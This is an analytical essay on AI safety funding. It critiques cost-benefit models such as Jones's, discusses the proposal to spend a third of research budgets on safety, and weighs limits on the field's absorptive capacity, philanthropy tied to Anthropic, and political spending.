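The percentages in the March 2025 version of the paper seem far too high for the assumptions behind them. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Yet the spending recommended in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 158% of one year's GDP, to remove only two-thirds of that risk.

The likely cause is that the model's equation counts the loss from lower consumption once, although people would bear it in each of the ten years. Counting it every year reduces the baseline answer to zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The other rows in the table also fall to zero, except the last, which falls to about 2.7%.

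Large spending can still be justified, but only if the risk is higher. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%, so a risk of 1% isn't enough. At a risk of 5% the best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year, and at 10% it is 15.8%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts either estimate can still reach his conclusion.

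The simple formula has the same problem. Spreading its 1.8% over ten years gives 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion, which is still far more than anyone spends now. The formula gives a positive answer where the full model gives zero because it assumes that the first dollars are extremely effective. In the full model, the first billion dollars removes hardly more risk than the tenth billion. So the economic case for a modest increase depends on whether some cheap and very useful safety work remains undone.

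Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also supports very large spending. It finds that a government trying to maximize welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if the risk is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. But the calculation compares a risky future with one in which the danger is gone and AI makes everyone extremely rich. It therefore gives the most that would be worth paying to eliminate the risk completely, and doesn't show that spending 10% would eliminate it.

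### Cheaper lives and unknown effects

If charities in poor countries can save a life for $5,000, as in the earlier objection, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. The world has about 8 billion people, so $1 billion of AI safety spending would have to lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 40,000 to save as many lives on average.

The standard for an American government agency is much lower. If it values each American life at $10 million, spending $1 billion only has to save 100 people on average, which means lowering the risk by 1 in 3.4 million. The two standards differ because $5,000 is what it costs to save a life through a charity, while $10 million is what the agency assumes Americans would pay to save an American life.

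The standard that applies depends on who is spending the money. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* answers the objection by saying that Jones was writing for policymakers, so he counted only American lives over about 20 years, as a normal government analysis would. That is a good answer for a government choosing between safety and private consumption. It doesn't help a donor who has already decided to give away $1 million and wants to save as many lives as possible, because that donor has to compare AI safety directly with malaria prevention.

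Another reply is that most people are less selfish than Jones's model assumes. The last row of his table adds concern for a future generation as large as today's population. Another extension of the model measures altruism by how much countries spend on saving lives through foreign aid. It divides income between consumption, aid and AI safety, and treats AI safety as benefiting everyone in the world. This raises the optimal spending on AI safety from 1.8% to 4% of GDP. The extension starts from Jones's simple formula, so it has the same problem with the ten years, but a country that pays to save strangers abroad still has a reason to protect them from AI as well.

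Governments don't behave consistently, though. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published discussion of Jones's paper, looks at defence against asteroids, which also threaten everyone at once. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion over ten years to lower the chance of losing its population by about 12 in a million. That is around $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. The country spent no more than this, although only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought that NASA shouldn't work on the problem.

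Asteroid spending is evidence of what governments will pay, which may be less than they should. If protection costs only $0.75 million per life, the $10 million standard implies that the country should buy more of it. Chevalier gives two reasons to expect governments to underspend on AI safety too. The public can't easily judge whether spending matches a small and disputed risk, and each country benefits from other countries' research, so it can leave them to pay for it.

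She also doubts that Jones's other benchmark, the pandemic, fits AI. Jones notes that the United States lost about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. But people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, whereas spending to prevent extinction protects the whole world, so people may be less willing to pay for it.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how much risk a dollar removes. In Jones's simulations, spending a year's GDP eliminates anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk, a range he didn't estimate from data. His formula also assumes that spending never increases the risk. Some people in AI safety think that others in the field have made the problem worse, for example by helping companies build more capable models. If they are right, a sudden $100 billion could do harm, which his formula can't show.

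### A third of research budgets

Some researchers propose a fixed share instead of making these calculations. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper, which appeared in *Science* in May 2024, has 25 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and Stuart Russell.

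The proposal covers more than severe risks. It includes work on supervising capable systems, understanding their inner workings and testing them for dangerous abilities, but also on reducing bias and reflecting the values of different populations. A company could therefore meet part of the target with work that neither the narrow nor the broad count includes.

If the five leading developers spend about $90 billion on computing for research and training in 2026, a third of that would be $30 billion. This is 11 times the generous estimate of $2.7 billion for safety computing, but only a tenth of Jones's $310 billion. The full target would be higher, because research budgets also include salaries.

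Bengio and colleagues don't show a calculation for the one-third figure. They describe it as comparable to spending on capabilities, although it would leave up to two-thirds for capabilities. They cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and argue that the field is behind schedule. These points support spending more than now, but they would support a share of 20% or 50% just as well.

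Setting safety funding at a fixed share of research budgets makes sense if the need for safety research grows in step with those budgets. This may be roughly true if more spending produces more dangerous models, each needing new tests. But if a company finds a way to train an equally dangerous model for half the price, a fixed share would also cut its safety budget by half. Under a cost-benefit calculation, the safety budget would stay the same unless the risk or the effectiveness of safety work changed.

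A fixed share has practical advantages because nobody has to agree on the chance of extinction, and the companies that create the risk pay to reduce it. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by fixing the share of computing before knowing how well safety research works, unless that research also makes models more capable. This exception matters because training models to follow instructions improves both safety and capability, so companies could label it as safety work to meet the target.

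### From "small" to "more money would help"

The neglectedness argument needs several premises, and a low total supports only one of them:

1. Advanced AI poses a severe risk.
2. Few resources go to reducing that risk, compared with its importance.
3. More work could reduce it.
4. Some of the best projects still lack resources.
5. New money can reach those projects, and people are available to do the work.

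If all five are true, an extra dollar should do an unusual amount of good. But a field can also be small because nobody knows what would help. A disease might get little research money because no treatment looks promising, and doubling the budget wouldn't necessarily produce a cure.

Bengio and colleagues are careful about the third premise. They say more research "may" make progress because researchers have done comparatively little on many of the technical problems, but they admit that technical work might not solve them in time.

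Recent growth weakens the argument because the field is now less neglected. The broad count grew about fivefold between 2024 and 2026, according to rough estimates. If results grow with the logarithm of resources, as 80,000 Hours assumes, an extra dollar now does about a fifth as much good as it did in 2024. The actual decline could be smaller, because the field now has more capable models to study and more trained people, or larger if the best organizations already have all the money they can use.

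### Finding people to spend it

A field's absorptive capacity is how much more money it can spend well with the people and organizations it has. AI safety's capacity is far below Jones's $310 billion, which would pay for 775,000 researchers at $400,000 each. About 1,100 people worked full-time in the field in 2025. Raising the money would also be difficult. Jones suggests a tax on the chips used for AI, but $310 billion is 43% of the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026.

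The more immediate limit is the number of people who decide on grants, which one 2026 estimate puts at 30 to 60 for the whole field. If they handled the $1.45 billion in this year's narrow count, each would be responsible for $24–48 million on average. They have to find projects, judge research that may take years to produce results, and notice when a well-written proposal is a bad idea.

Coefficient Giving says its main limit is a shortage of its own staff, but it also sees more promising projects than people to work on them, so hiring more grantmakers wouldn't be enough. Through its new programme, Project Tailwind, it is looking for people who could start ambitious AI safety organizations, especially people who work at AI companies.

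Extra money can still help. If Coefficient Giving can't examine a good project in time, another funder with its own staff can support it. Money can also relieve the shortage by paying for training, recruitment and new grantmakers. But a donor who gives Coefficient Giving another $100 million may achieve less than one who finds a project it has missed.

Coefficient Giving's rapid growth suggests that the field can absorb more money than many people would have expected. One of its grantmakers, Julian Hazell, wrote that when his team tripled, it made about three times as many grants, with about the same impact per dollar. This is the best available evidence against rapidly diminishing returns, but Hazell was judging his own team's work, and many of the grants are too recent to have produced results.

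Even a commitment as large as the $160 million for Resolution leaves open whether the money can be spent well. If the new organization spent it all on researchers at $400,000 each, it could employ 400 of them for a year, equal to more than a third of the 2025 workforce. It will presumably spend the money over a longer period and use some of it for computing, but its success depends on whom it can hire. If it recruits mainly from other safety groups, the field will grow much less than you would expect from the size of the grant.

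Computing is easier to buy in large amounts. If 1,000 researchers each needed $1 million of it a year, the field could use another $1 billion a year without hiring anyone. Higher salaries could attract people from AI companies, but they could also just go to people who would have worked on safety anyway.

Coefficient Giving wants to spend before the field is ready. It argues that organizations need time to hire and make plans, so money now is worth more than money in two years. In Gan's model, starting early also helps because knowledge gained sooner protects people for more of the dangerous period. But donors who wait can learn which approaches work. Waiting makes more sense for donors who expect dangerous AI in 20 years than for those who expect it in three.

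### Anthropic's founders and employees

Coefficient Giving is also expanding because it expects new donors, and the largest group may come from Anthropic, whose founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge was worth about $21 billion in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported an estimated net worth of $3.7 billion for each founder, and its value rose to $112 billion at November's IPO price.

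According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the founders' pledge isn't binding, and its value depends on the share price. If the price falls by half before the founders give anything away, the $112 billion will shrink to $56 billion.

Employees may give large sums too. Anthropic matches their donations of shares, and about half of them take part, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* passes on these estimates from the technology site TechCrunch:

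| Source | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | about $80 billion |
| Employees' pledges | about $23 billion |
| Anthropic's matching donations | about $53 billion |

The company gives three shares for each one that longer-serving employees donate and one for each that newer staff donate, so its contribution is more than twice theirs. The fund may receive another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by more than 50% compared with the price at its stock-market debut.

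Little of this is certain to go to AI safety. The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and it may also pay groups of people directly. The fund is a company owned by Anthropic, not a charitable foundation, so it doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish tax returns, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that employees will favour AI safety and groups connected with effective altruism, not all of which work on AI.

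If the founders gave 10% of their $112 billion to AI safety over ten years, they would give $1.1 billion a year, about three-quarters of the narrow count for 2026. The money may not arrive quickly, even once employees are free to sell their shares. KSL quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who says that few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes, though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. Some employees may put their shares into donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants later, so their donations could take years to reach a charity.

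### Money for politics

Political work can use money faster than research can. A campaign can buy $10 million of advertising in a week, while a laboratory might need a year to hire 25 good researchers. Some advocates therefore want to put billions into lobbying, elections and mass media while safety research grows.

In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht warns that donations from newly rich AI employees could backfire. He expects these donors to find only a few established advocacy groups, most of which favour similar tactics. If their money "flows too narrowly and visibly", he argues, it will provoke opponents and make politicians suspicious of the whole subject. He says the AI industry's conspicuous spending has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI.

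Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strictest state rules for advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce and provided more money for the government body that tests AI models. In return, it would have overridden many state laws, as the industry wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected the deal, and one connected with Public First ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht worries that other politicians who care about AI safety will learn not to propose compromises.

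He admits he liked the draft and that the bill would probably have failed anyway. The groups also had reason to reject it, because they expected a better deal later as the public became more concerned about AI. Their alliance with unions and child-safety campaigners had helped defeat an earlier attempt to block state laws, and many of those allies would never have accepted this bill. The episode shows that people who want AI safety disagree about tactics, but not which tactics work.

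The 2026 elections give his broader warning some support, since Alex Bores thought Leading the Future's attacks on him had drawn attention to AI as an issue. Safety donors' money could backfire in the same way, especially if voters see Anthropic employees' gifts as more industry influence.

Leicht wants donors to support a wider range of groups, including some that work with politicians the existing groups can't reach. This would reduce the damage if one strategy failed. Safety donors would also sometimes pay for both sides of an argument, with one group lobbying for a bill and another against it. That would waste some money, but it may be better than giving one group enough money to decide which compromises every politician can consider.
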